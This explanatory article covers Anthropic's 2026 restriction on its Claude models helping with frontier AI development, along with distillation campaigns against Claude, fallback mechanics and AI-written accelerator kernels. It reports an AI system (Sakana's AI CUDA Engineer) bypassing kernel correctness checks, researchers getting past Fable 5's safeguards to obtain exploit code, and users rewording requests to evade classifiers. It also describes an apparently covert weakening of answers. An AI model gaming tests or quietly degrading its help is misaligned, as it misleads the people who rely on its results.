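# Restrictions on using AI models to build frontier AI: accelerator kernels, classifiers and the debate over slowing competitors

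## Background: AI models that help build AI models, and earlier limits on rivals' use of them

A frontier language model is one of the most capable AI models of its time for reading and writing text and computer code. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train such models and sell access to them. Much of the work of training a model is programming, which the models now do well, so a company that sells access to its best model also sells help with building the next one, including to its rivals. Since at least 2023, AI developers have used their terms of service to forbid rivals from getting some or all of this help. In a disputed step in June 2026, Anthropic went further and began limiting what its strongest public models will do for people who develop frontier language models.

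### How developers build a frontier language model

Developers begin building a model by collecting text. In the system card (a public report on a model's training and testing) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. A crawler collects the web pages, and other programs remove duplicates and sort documents so that engineers can filter them. Engineers call this software the pretraining pipeline. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning.

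Developers train frontier AI models on thousands of accelerators at once, because no single chip could do the work in a reasonable time. Accelerators are chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, directly on an accelerator. A model repeats the same few operations an enormous number of times, so a faster kernel saves time in both training and use.

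Distributed training infrastructure is the software that makes these accelerators work as one machine. It gives each chip a share of the data, a share of the model's parameters, or both. The chips must exchange results at every step, or the copies of the model on different machines will no longer match. In a run of this size some chips are always failing, so the software has to detect each failure, replace the faulty machine and resume from a recent saved state. Small inefficiencies are expensive because they keep thousands of chips waiting.

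Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In its notice on model training, Anthropic describes a loop in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, human reviewers judge them for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the better kind of response more likely. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of good answers.

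A developer can also change a finished model with little computation. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the developer trains only a small number of parameters, often in an added component. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activity while it runs, to push its answers in a chosen direction. A user who sees only the answers cannot easily tell whether either technique is in use.

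The last step is serving, which means running the model for customers, many requests at a time. Developers apply most of their controls at this step. One such control is a classifier, an automated check that reads a request, and what the model reads or writes, and decides whether the request falls in a restricted category. If it does, the system may use a fallback, which means handing the request to a less capable model and telling the user.

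Coding agents are language models with permission to edit files, run programs and read the results. They can help with every step above because every step is largely software, though they cannot supply the chips or the electricity. An agent can write filters for a pretraining pipeline, find out why a run on a thousand chips has stalled, rewrite a slow kernel or build the tests that a new model must pass. Without writing any code, models also generate synthetic data, as in Anthropic's own training mix, and can grade another model's answers in place of human reviewers.

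Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. It comes in degrees, and it can be under way while people still choose the goals and check the results.

### Anthropic's model names

Anthropic sells its Claude language models in tiers. Fable and Mythos make up the top tier, and Opus is the tier below. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights (parameters) but different safeguards. When Anthropic released them in June 2026, it offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted organisations that defend critical software infrastructure. It made Fable 5 generally available with added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts at distillation. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities.

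When one of these classifiers sent a request to a fallback model, that model was Claude Opus 4.8, a tier below Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had trained. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did.

### What the terms of service forbid

Companies restricted rivals' use of their models by contract years before they built classifiers to enforce such limits. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), last modified in March of that year, barred customers from using the services "to develop machine learning models or related technology". That sentence makes no exception for models that don't compete with Google. OpenAI's business terms of August 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) were narrower. They barred customers from using the output of its models to develop AI models that compete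 with its products, but allowed them to use it for models that mainly sort or classify data.

OpenAI has kept roughly that position. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Europe Terms of Use* both say that consumers may not "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Under the exceptions in OpenAI's business agreement, customers may train a classifier on the output if they do not distribute or sell the classifier, and may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. Google's wording for developers is now closer to OpenAI's than it was in 2023. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit using the services "to develop models that compete with the Services".

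Anthropic has separate clauses for businesses and individuals. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* bar businesses from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval, and from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so. This clause is broader than OpenAI's in that it covers competing products of any kind, not only models.

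Anthropic's rule also applies to using the service, while OpenAI's applies to using the output. The difference may be small for engineering help, because code from a coding agent is output. A rival that put such code into the training infrastructure for a competing model would seem to break both companies' rules. Read this way, none of these clauses is limited to distillation.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since October of that year, prohibit developing competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, this would bar a student from asking Claude for help with a spam filter. On a more generous reading, "including" limits the ban to models that compete with Claude, but the clause does not repeat the word "competing" where the commercial terms do.

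Anthropic's guidance favours the generous reading but doesn't quite settle the matter. Its help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, permits uses such as sentiment analysis, summarisation, semantic search and anomaly detection, and prohibits others such as general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. Yet the page opens with a general ban on training or developing AI models without written permission. It also forbids "using Outputs as training targets", even though the sentiment classifier it allows would ordinarily be built by training on Claude's labels.

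The help page also gives reasons for the rule. Anthropic argues that a model trained on Claude's answers lacks Claude's safety measures, and that Anthropic cannot monitor what happens to such a model. The company also objects to customers using its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors. The safety reason and the commercial reason both favour the same rule, so it is hard to tell from the rule alone which matters more. The same is true of the 2026 restriction.

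To enforce these clauses, a company first has to notice a breach, and a customer who asks for help with a training script looks much like any other programmer. Anthropic may suspend a business customer when it reasonably believes that the customer has broken the restrictions, and may ask customers to verify who they are and what they are using Claude for. OpenAI reserves a similar right to suspend.

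### Access withdrawn from named companies

In 2025 Anthropic twice cut a named company's access to Claude. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, lost most of its access in June, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that these reports were the main reason, saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited a shortage of computing capacity. His explanation did not rely on any breach of contract by Windsurf.

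The other case did involve an alleged breach. On August 1, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, the interface through which software calls the model. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. The spokesperson called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI replied that it had used the API to benchmark its progress, which is standard in the industry, and not to work on its own code.

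The two accounts concern different activities, since comparing a new model with a rival's is not the same as having the rival's model write code for it. The public statements do not establish how much of either took place. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Crouse understood that to include OpenAI, while The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would still qualify. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it had not restricted Anthropic's access to OpenAI's API in return.

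Anthropic also excludes customers by country and ownership. It does not allow the use of Claude in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026), and in 2025 it extended the exclusion to Chinese-controlled companies operating elsewhere. By February 2026 it said that, for national security reasons, it offered no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

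All of these measures targeted particular customers. Anthropic refused Windsurf, OpenAI and Chinese-owned firms because of who they were or what it believed they had done, and it left Claude's abilities unchanged for everyone else.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Customers who are barred from a model can return under another name. On February 23, 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of doing this on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique, which developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it objected to competitors distilling Claude without permission.

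| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | How Anthropic attributed the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
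| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration | Metadata and infrastructure, with timings checked against its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for roughly four fifths of the traffic and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about one per cent. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest but may not have been the least useful. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek had Claude write out step by step the reasoning behind finished answers, which yields training data for a reasoning model. It also had Claude score answers against a rubric to provide the reward for reinforcement learning, so Claude was doing part of DeepSeek's post-training. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic found it, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

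The accounts came through commercial proxy services, which resell access and spread the traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic responded by using classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" to recognise the patterns. It also tightened verification for the education, research and start-up accounts that the resellers exploited most often, and shared technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It said it was also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers.

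Anthropic published counts and its methods of attribution, but not the underlying records, and Fortune (2026) reported its claims as an allegation. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the claims. Anthropic's description of the traffic is specific enough to be credible, and it says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms.

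Anthropic has less support for its larger claim that the rapid progress of these developers depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It argues that distillation therefore strengthens the case for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It does not measure how much training on Claude's outputs improved any of the three companies' models, and the effect of sixteen million exchanges on a model depends on what else went into the training.

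Anthropic's distillation defences look for patterns across many requests. The approximate sample prompt in its account asks for careful data analysis and looks harmless on its own, but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Engineering help leaves no such pattern. An engineer at a rival company who asks a coding agent to repair a stalled training run may send only a few messages and get working code without copying the model's abilities. The distillation defences would have little to detect, and Anthropic could act under its contract only after learning of the breach, as it did with OpenAI. Under the June 2026 restriction, a classifier checks the task when the request is made, and help from the strongest model is blocked if the task is restricted, whether or not Anthropic knows who the person works for.

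## What Anthropic restricts, and how the scope changed during 2026

Anthropic calls the restricted category "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). It introduced the restriction on June 9, 2026, the day it released Fable 5. By late 2026 the restriction covered all three Fable models and Opus 5.5, a model from the tier below. At first, Claude gave weaker help without telling the user. Anthropic soon changed this, and it now sends flagged requests to a less capable model and tells the user. Its examples of restricted work have also changed and now include writing kernels for certain chips.

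### The hidden safeguard of June 9

Anthropic announced the restriction in Section 1.5 of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then rewrote that section two days later. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, had already copied much of the original. In that version, Anthropic described "new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at frontier LLM development, and gave three examples: building pretraining pipelines, building distributed training infrastructure, and designing accelerators.

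Unlike Fable 5's other new safeguards, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, the safeguard for AI development was invisible to the user. Fable 5 itself still answered the request, but Anthropic made the answer less useful "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user never sees. Steering vectors and fine-tuning act on the model itself. Anthropic's wording, "such as", leaves it unclear which of these methods it used.

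An engineer who asked Fable 5 why a training run kept stalling on a thousand chips might have received a plausible reply that missed the cause. The engineer could not have known whether the problem was too hard for the model or Anthropic had restricted the model. Willison believed this was the first silent intervention of its kind that Anthropic had announced.

In its chapter on model welfare, Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the hidden safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, and Anthropic observed what it calls apparent distress in the model as a result. The released version did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguard. At least in prototype, the safeguard impaired the model's reasoning, which is a deeper change than omitting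 a few facts from its answer.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard, which weakens the help a model gives, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could be large. If they each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of it or more. Companies that build language models probably send much more than average, which would lower that share.

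Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in a newsletter about AI research, quotes Anthropic's early data from the launch, in which more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Anthropic added that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But the hidden safeguard never triggered a fallback, so a session in which it weakened the answers would have counted among the 95%, and the comparison with Mythos 5 would have been wrong for that session. The safeguard affected so little traffic that this would hardly change the overall average, but the comparison could have misled an affected customer.

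The announcement was easy to miss. The system card is 319 pages long, and its executive summary gives only biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas where Fable 5 has extra safeguards. The card refers readers to the launch post for the reasoning behind the cybersecurity, biology and chemistry classifiers, but it explains the restriction on AI development in its own Section 1.5. Interconnects described the restriction as the part of the safety story that fell "under the fold".

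### The change to a visible fallback

Researchers, developers and policy experts began objecting on social media within hours of the release, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026, in Fortune). Their common complaint was that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Anthropic then told Fortune it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologised. Anthropic gave Wired much the same statement.

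Willison (2026) recorded a longer explanation from Anthropic's ClaudeDevs account on June 11. Starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did, with a notice to the user each time. API customers would receive a reason for the refusal.

ClaudeDevs also explained why Anthropic had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, for example by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so a visible classifier has to catch many variations and takes time to build. People can't tell when they have triggered a hidden safeguard, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release Fable 5 sooner. Anthropic now said that users should be able to see which safeguards it had in place, and why.

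Anthropic apologized for the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category altogether.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives with the visible version while the company refined its classifiers. The 0.03% estimate applies to the narrower, hidden version, so it is a poor guide to how often the visible classifier triggers. The revised Section 1.5 does not include a new estimate.

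Anthropic published the revised card on June 11, with a changelog. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the reversal took less than 48 hours. The three examples of restricted work stayed the same, so on paper the change affected only the method, not the scope. But the surrounding language changed slightly. Anthropic had originally written that the interventions "will not affect the vast majority of coding work". It now wrote that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research", which is less certain but more relevant to the people concerned. The new text also describes classifiers that detect "topics" related to accelerating frontier AI development, where the original described requests aimed at such development. The new wording is broader if read strictly, because someone can raise a topic without trying to build anything.

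In the revised text, Anthropic says its reason is concern about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. It also repeats that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks its terms. One heading in the card still calls the first version "competitive use safeguards". That name fits the terms-of-service clause better than the safety concern, though a heading is weak evidence of motive.

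Two of the smaller edits are to the part of the card where Anthropic assesses whether Claude, if it had harmful aims of its own, might undermine research at another well-resourced AI developer. Anthropic removed a footnote on the alignment properties of models under the hidden safeguard (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend) as no longer relevant. It also deleted the word "further" to make clear that the safeguard for AI development no longer differed in kind from Fable 5's others.

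### The suspension of Fable 5 and its return

The new arrangement was in use only briefly before Fable 5 went offline. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

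The order followed a report about cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had begun to return a few days earlier, for a set of US organisations that the government approved on June 26.

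In its account, Anthropic does not connect the order with the restriction on AI development. The change it describes to Fable 5's safeguards is a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. From July onwards, a programmer working on a language model might have set it off and had a request fall back to Opus 4.8. A fallback during AI work is therefore weak evidence that the restriction on AI development was the cause.

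### Later models and the addition of kernels

Anthropic applied the restriction to some, but not all, of the models it released in the following months. Opus 5, released by September 1, has no classifier for frontier LLM development. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, and Fable 5.2, released on November 9, both have one. Opus 5.5 has one too, and was the first model below the top tier to have the restriction. Sonnet 5.5 also switches models for some requests. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5's rules for this separately, and it is unclear from the help pages for Fable and Opus whether those rules cover AI development.

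Those two Anthropic help pages are the best guide to the current rules: *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5. The table compares their wording with that of the two versions of the June card.

| Date and source | Models | Examples of restricted work | Treatment of a flagged request |
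|---|---|---|---|
| June 9, original card, quoted by Willison | Fable 5 | "building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, or ML accelerator design" | Weaker answer from Fable 5, without notice |
| June 11, revised card, Anthropic | Fable 5 | The same three | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 in the apps; refusal with a reason on the API |
| Late 2026, undated help page, Anthropic | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | "distributed training infrastructure, ML accelerator design, and kernel development for certain non-standard chips" | Visible fallback to Opus 5 in the apps; refusal with a reason on the API |
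| Late 2026, undated help page, Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | "kernel development for certain ML accelerators" | The same |

Neither list from June includes kernel development. The Fable help page is undated, but it covers Fable 5.2, so the current version dates from November 9 or later. The phrase about kernels may be older, because Anthropic updates the page over time, and one passage on billing describes error rates "as of September 2026". The public documents therefore show that Anthropic added kernels to its published examples after the June card, but not in which month.

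Anthropic no longer lists pretraining pipelines among its examples, but it may still restrict Fable 5.2 from helping with them. It introduces each list with "such as" or "for example", so the lists are not exhaustive. For the same reason, the addition of kernels could mean that Anthropic widened the restriction, or that it disclosed something its classifiers already covered.

The two phrases for kernels may well describe the same thing, since Anthropic calls Opus 5.5's classifiers "similar to Fable models". Neither help page names the chips. Anthropic does not confirm that an Nvidia GPU, the most widely used kind of accelerator, counts as standard, though an engineer who writes kernels for one might guess so. None of the four wordings defines a frontier model, for instance by the amount of computation used to train it. With each wording, Anthropic gives an assurance that the restriction is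 narrow. For Opus 5.5, it expects no effect on the vast majority of "traditional AI or ML development, research, or general coding".

Anthropic's more prominent announcements have continued to leave the restriction out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on it, and the summary again names biology and cybersecurity as its examples. The opening of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Customers who read only these descriptions would have little reason to expect Fable to switch models over a question about training infrastructure, although since June 11 they learn of the switch when it happens.

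### Where a flagged request goes

In June, flagged requests about AI development went to Opus 4.8. Those flagged on the Fable models and Opus 5.5 now go to Opus 5, which has no classifier for this category and answers as well as it can. The restriction therefore limits the quality of Claude's help with frontier LLM development but does not block that help. An engineer at a rival company can also avoid the classifier by selecting Opus 5 from the start.

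Flagged requests now go to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as better than Opus 4.8 "across the board", so they should get better answers than they did in June, even though the restriction covers more models. Anthropic has been stricter about cybersecurity, where flagged requests to Fable still go to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic does not explain why Opus 5.5 has the classifier and Opus 5 does not. It says its general policy is to match safeguards to each model's capability, and it attributes Opus 5.5's biology classifiers to gains over Opus 5. If it reasoned the same way about AI development, it judged Opus 5.5, but not Opus 5, capable enough to warrant the restriction.

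By default, the Claude apps, including the coding agent Claude Code, automatically rerun a blocked request on the weaker model in the same conversation, show a notice, and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on that model until the user changes it. Changing back may not help, because the original request is still part of the conversation and can set off the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing the message before retrying. Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model.

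The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user did not type can trigger a block. This matters most for coding agents, which may open dozens of files in one task.

Customers who call Claude through the API get no automatic fallback to another model unless they set one up. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason with a category, such as AI development or cybersecurity. The response has the status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only for error codes could treat the refusal as a normal answer. Customers can write their own code to retry with another model, or opt in to have Anthropic's servers do so, in which case the response records the change of model.

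Anthropic treats distillation more harshly than a rival's requests for help with its own training software, which a weaker model answers. When Claude's classifiers detect an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, such as a prompt that asks for its full chain of thought, they block the request and no other model answers it.

Life-science organisations and people who do defensive security work can apply to Anthropic for verified access, which lifts some of its other safeguards once it has checked their identity and purpose. The help pages describe no such programme for people who build or study language models.

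### Who pays for a flagged request

Anthropic charges customers for requests that its classifiers block before Claude has written anything if the category is frontier LLM development, biology or distillation. In other categories, such as cybersecurity, an early block is free. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false positive rates are lowest in these three categories. It doesn't give the rates on either help page, so customers can't tell from those pages how often the classifiers are wrong.

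If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for the text written up to that point, at the rates of the model that produced it. When another model then takes over, Anthropic charges for its answer separately, at that model's rates. The customer also gets a credit for the lost cache. (A cache keeps a processed copy of the earlier conversation so that the model need not work through it again, and a different model cannot use that copy.)

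The charge for a refusal is small for a short question but can add up for an agent. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, the fragments in which a model reads text. If Anthropic charges this ordinary price for a refusal and none of the input is in the cache, a customer whose coding agent had read 200,000 tokens of a company's software would pay $1.60 for the refusal, and pay again for the answer from Opus 5. On the same assumptions, someone who sent 10,000 test prompts of 1,000 tokens each to find out what the classifier blocks would pay $80. That would hardly deter a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The charge may do more against people who run large numbers of automated attempts, but an honest customer whose agent works with a lot of text could pay more per mistaken refusal than an attacker pays per test prompt.

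### Other developers

No comparable classifier from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or another large developer is publicly known. OpenAI's and Google's contracts, like Anthropic's, prohibit using their models or outputs to develop competing models, but neither company has announced that its models give weaker help to people who build language models.

That record is better evidence about visible controls than about hidden ones. If another company redirected requests and told its users, some would presumably have complained in public, as Fable 5's users did. A hidden safeguard would be much harder to spot. The public learned of Anthropic's because the company described it in a system card. If a developer used the same methods without disclosing them, its customers could do little more than suspect that the model was worse at some tasks than at others.

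## Why kernel writing for certain chips is on the list

Anthropic lists kernel development as a restricted task in its help pages, but doesn't explain there why the task is restricted, or why only for certain chips. A likely reason is that a chip comes close to its advertised speed only with good kernels, and few people can write them. Nvidia's chips already have many good kernels, while most other accelerators have few. A model that writes kernels well could therefore make a little-used chip much more useful to its owner.

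### How a kernel works

An accelerator does arithmetic far faster than it can fetch the numbers to work on. It keeps most of its data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a large memory beside the processor, which has a much smaller and faster memory of its own. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written kernels for Google's TPUs, reports that one such chip, the TPU v6e, can do 918 trillion operations a second but can read only 1.64 trillion bytes a second from HBM. Unless a kernel does about 560 operations for every byte it reads, some of the arithmetic units will be idle.

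A kernel copies a piece of the input from HBM into the fast memory, does the arithmetic, and writes the result back. A good kernel also starts copying the next piece while it works on the current one. Pallas, Google's language for TPU kernels, gives programmers explicit control over these copies. *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026) describes this control in one widely useful kernel.

Tiling means working on blocks of data small enough for the fast memory, so the kernel can use each number many times before discarding it. Suppose the TPU multiplies two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, at two bytes per number. Each of the 67 million results depends on a whole row of one matrix and a whole column of the other. A kernel that fetched both from HBM for every result would read 2.2 trillion bytes, which takes 1.3 seconds, although the arithmetic takes only 1.2 milliseconds. If the kernel instead computes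 the results in tiles of 1,024 by 1,024, it can use each fetched number 1,024 times. Reading then takes about 1.3 milliseconds, roughly as long as the arithmetic.

The best tile size depends on the chip and the operation. Tschand and colleagues tried 203 configurations of eight expert-written kernels, and in one case the best configuration was 2.79 times as fast as the default.

A kernel must also fit the chip's arithmetic units. The v6e multiplies matrices in blocks of 256 by 256, so a matrix 300 columns wide fills one block and only 44 columns of the next, wasting about 40% of the capacity. GPUs need a different approach because they spread work over thousands of parallel threads, whereas a TPU carries out one sequence of instructions on wide rows of numbers.

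Fusing means combining several operations in one kernel. Suppose a model adds a constant to every number in a 1 GB tensor (an array of numbers), multiplies the results by another constant, and sets any negative results to zero. With a separate kernel for each operation, each kernel reads 1 GB and writes 1 GB, so the chip moves 6 GB in total. A fused kernel reads each number once, applies all three operations and writes the result once, so the chip moves 2 GB.

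At an assumed memory bandwidth of 3 TB a second, the separate kernels take 2.0 milliseconds and the fused kernel takes 0.67. Nvidia advertises 3.3 TB a second for its H100 chip, according to Hazy Research (2025), a group at Stanford University. If such operations make up 20% of a training step, making them three times faster shortens the whole step by about 13%. A developer with 10,000 chips could then train about as fast as it could with 11,500 chips before the change.

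Starting a kernel also takes time. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) measured about 2.1 microseconds per launch on an H100. That hardly matters for a kernel that runs for a millisecond, but it adds up when a model launches many tiny kernels for every word it generates. Each kernel also has to wait for the slowest part of the one before it. If a kernel divides its work into 512 blocks on a chip with 148 processors, the last round has only 68 blocks, leaving 80 processors idle.

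A megakernel avoids most of this waiting by fusing a long chain of operations into one launch. *AutoMegaKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes software that turns a whole language model into a single kernel, which also avoids sending intermediate results through HBM between operations.

Megakernels also save time in large training runs. Sul, Brown and colleagues, at the coding company Cursor, report that mixture-of-experts layers can take more than half the time needed to train their model Composer. They wrote one kernel that handles all of a layer's arithmetic and communication between chips, and Cursor now trains with it on tens of thousands of GPUs.

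### Why Nvidia's chips have better software

Engineers using Nvidia chips rarely need to write common kernels from scratch. Libraries such as cuBLAS and CUTLASS supply fast matrix multiplication, and the Triton language makes new GPU kernels easier to write. Engineers and AI models can also learn from a large amount of public code in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

Zheng, Li and colleagues explain in *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026) that highly optimised CUDA kernels do not carry over to chips such as Huawei's Ascend, because the memory and instructions are too different. The programming languages also differ. Kernel writers use Ascend C for Huawei's chips, and *MaxKernel* (2026) lists Pallas for TPUs, the Neuron Kernel Interface for Amazon's Trainium, and Triton and a second language for MTIA, Meta's in-house accelerator.

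A compiler, which translates ordinary model code into instructions for the chip, can do part of a kernel writer's job. Google's XLA compiler already uses 60 to 95% of the TPU's matrix capacity for large matrix multiplications. It does much worse on attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to others in the text. Tschand and colleagues found expert kernels 3.9 times as fast as XLA's code for one common form of attention, and 6.9 times as fast for another form useful for serving many requests at once. A company without those kernels would need several times as many chips to do the same work.

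Google's public library had good expert kernels for only eight of the 17 production operations in the test. Kernel writers need to know both machine learning and hardware, and Tschand and colleagues say there are too few of them to keep up with new models and chips. AI that could do this work would probably help owners of less common chips the most, since Nvidia's customers already have good libraries.

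### What AI systems can do on Nvidia's chips

The original *KernelBench* (Ouyang et al., 2025) tests whether models can write fast, correct kernels for 250 pieces of code in PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models. KernelBench-Mega, a later benchmark with a different maintainer, tests coding agents on writing megakernels. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported its results in *Import AI 464* in July 2026.

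| Model | Speed relative to the baseline | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.71 times | CUDA |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.4 times | Triton |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.14 times | Triton |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.34 times | Triton |

The baseline was optimised PyTorch code, and the hardware was an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, an Nvidia workstation card. Fable 5 fused all the work for each generated token into a single launch, while the other high-scoring entries needed 4 to 14. Even so, its kernel was only about 30% faster than the one from Opus 4.8, which answered Fable's flagged requests at the time.

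In a funding request on Manifund, the benchmark's maintainer also gives the figure of 18.7 and calls Fable's entry the first genuine single-launch megakernel on the benchmark. The maintainer publishes the full transcript of every run and checks each one for cheating before listing the result, and several impressive entries have failed.

Fable 5's 18.7-fold speed-up is relative to PyTorch, so it doesn't show how the model's kernels compare with a specialist's. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues criticise benchmarks that reward speed-ups over a software baseline, because a slow baseline makes any kernel look good. They prefer to measure how close a kernel comes to the limits of the hardware. *FastKernels* uses a harder baseline, production-quality code. The best agent reached 0.94 times the speed of that code, and two weaker agents reached 0.78 and 0.53.

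AI systems can still beat well-tuned code in some cases. *KForge* (2026) reports AI-written kernels that made a language model run faster on an Nvidia B200 than it did with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own optimised software. Its conclusion describes gains in the low single digits as valuable at large scale. On Nvidia's chips, then, AI systems can quickly produce kernels far better than ordinary PyTorch code, but specialists' software may already provide much of that gain.

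Models have also gamed these tests. The AI CUDA Engineer, a system that Sakana AI announced in 2025, bypassed the correctness checks for some of its kernels. Other tests measured the wrong thing even when the model didn't cheat. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes dozens of tasks that took only microseconds on an H100, so the time to launch the kernel could hide the difference between a good kernel and a poor one.

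### What AI systems can do on other chips

Models have had much more trouble writing kernels for chips that have little public code. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 four attempts at each of a set of simple kernels. It wrote correct CUDA for 92% of them but correct Ascend C for only 14%. For harder tasks, which combine several operations, the rates were 90% and 2%.

The researchers then built EvoKernel, a system that stores successful code, failures and lessons from earlier attempts, and learns which of these help with the next attempt. It does this without changing the model's parameters. Each method in the table had at most 30 attempts per kernel.

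| Method for writing Ascend C | Correct kernels, GPT-5.2 | Correct kernels, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 11% | 4.5% |
| Revision after feedback | 22% | 6% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 46% | not tested |
| EvoKernel | 83% | 9.5% |

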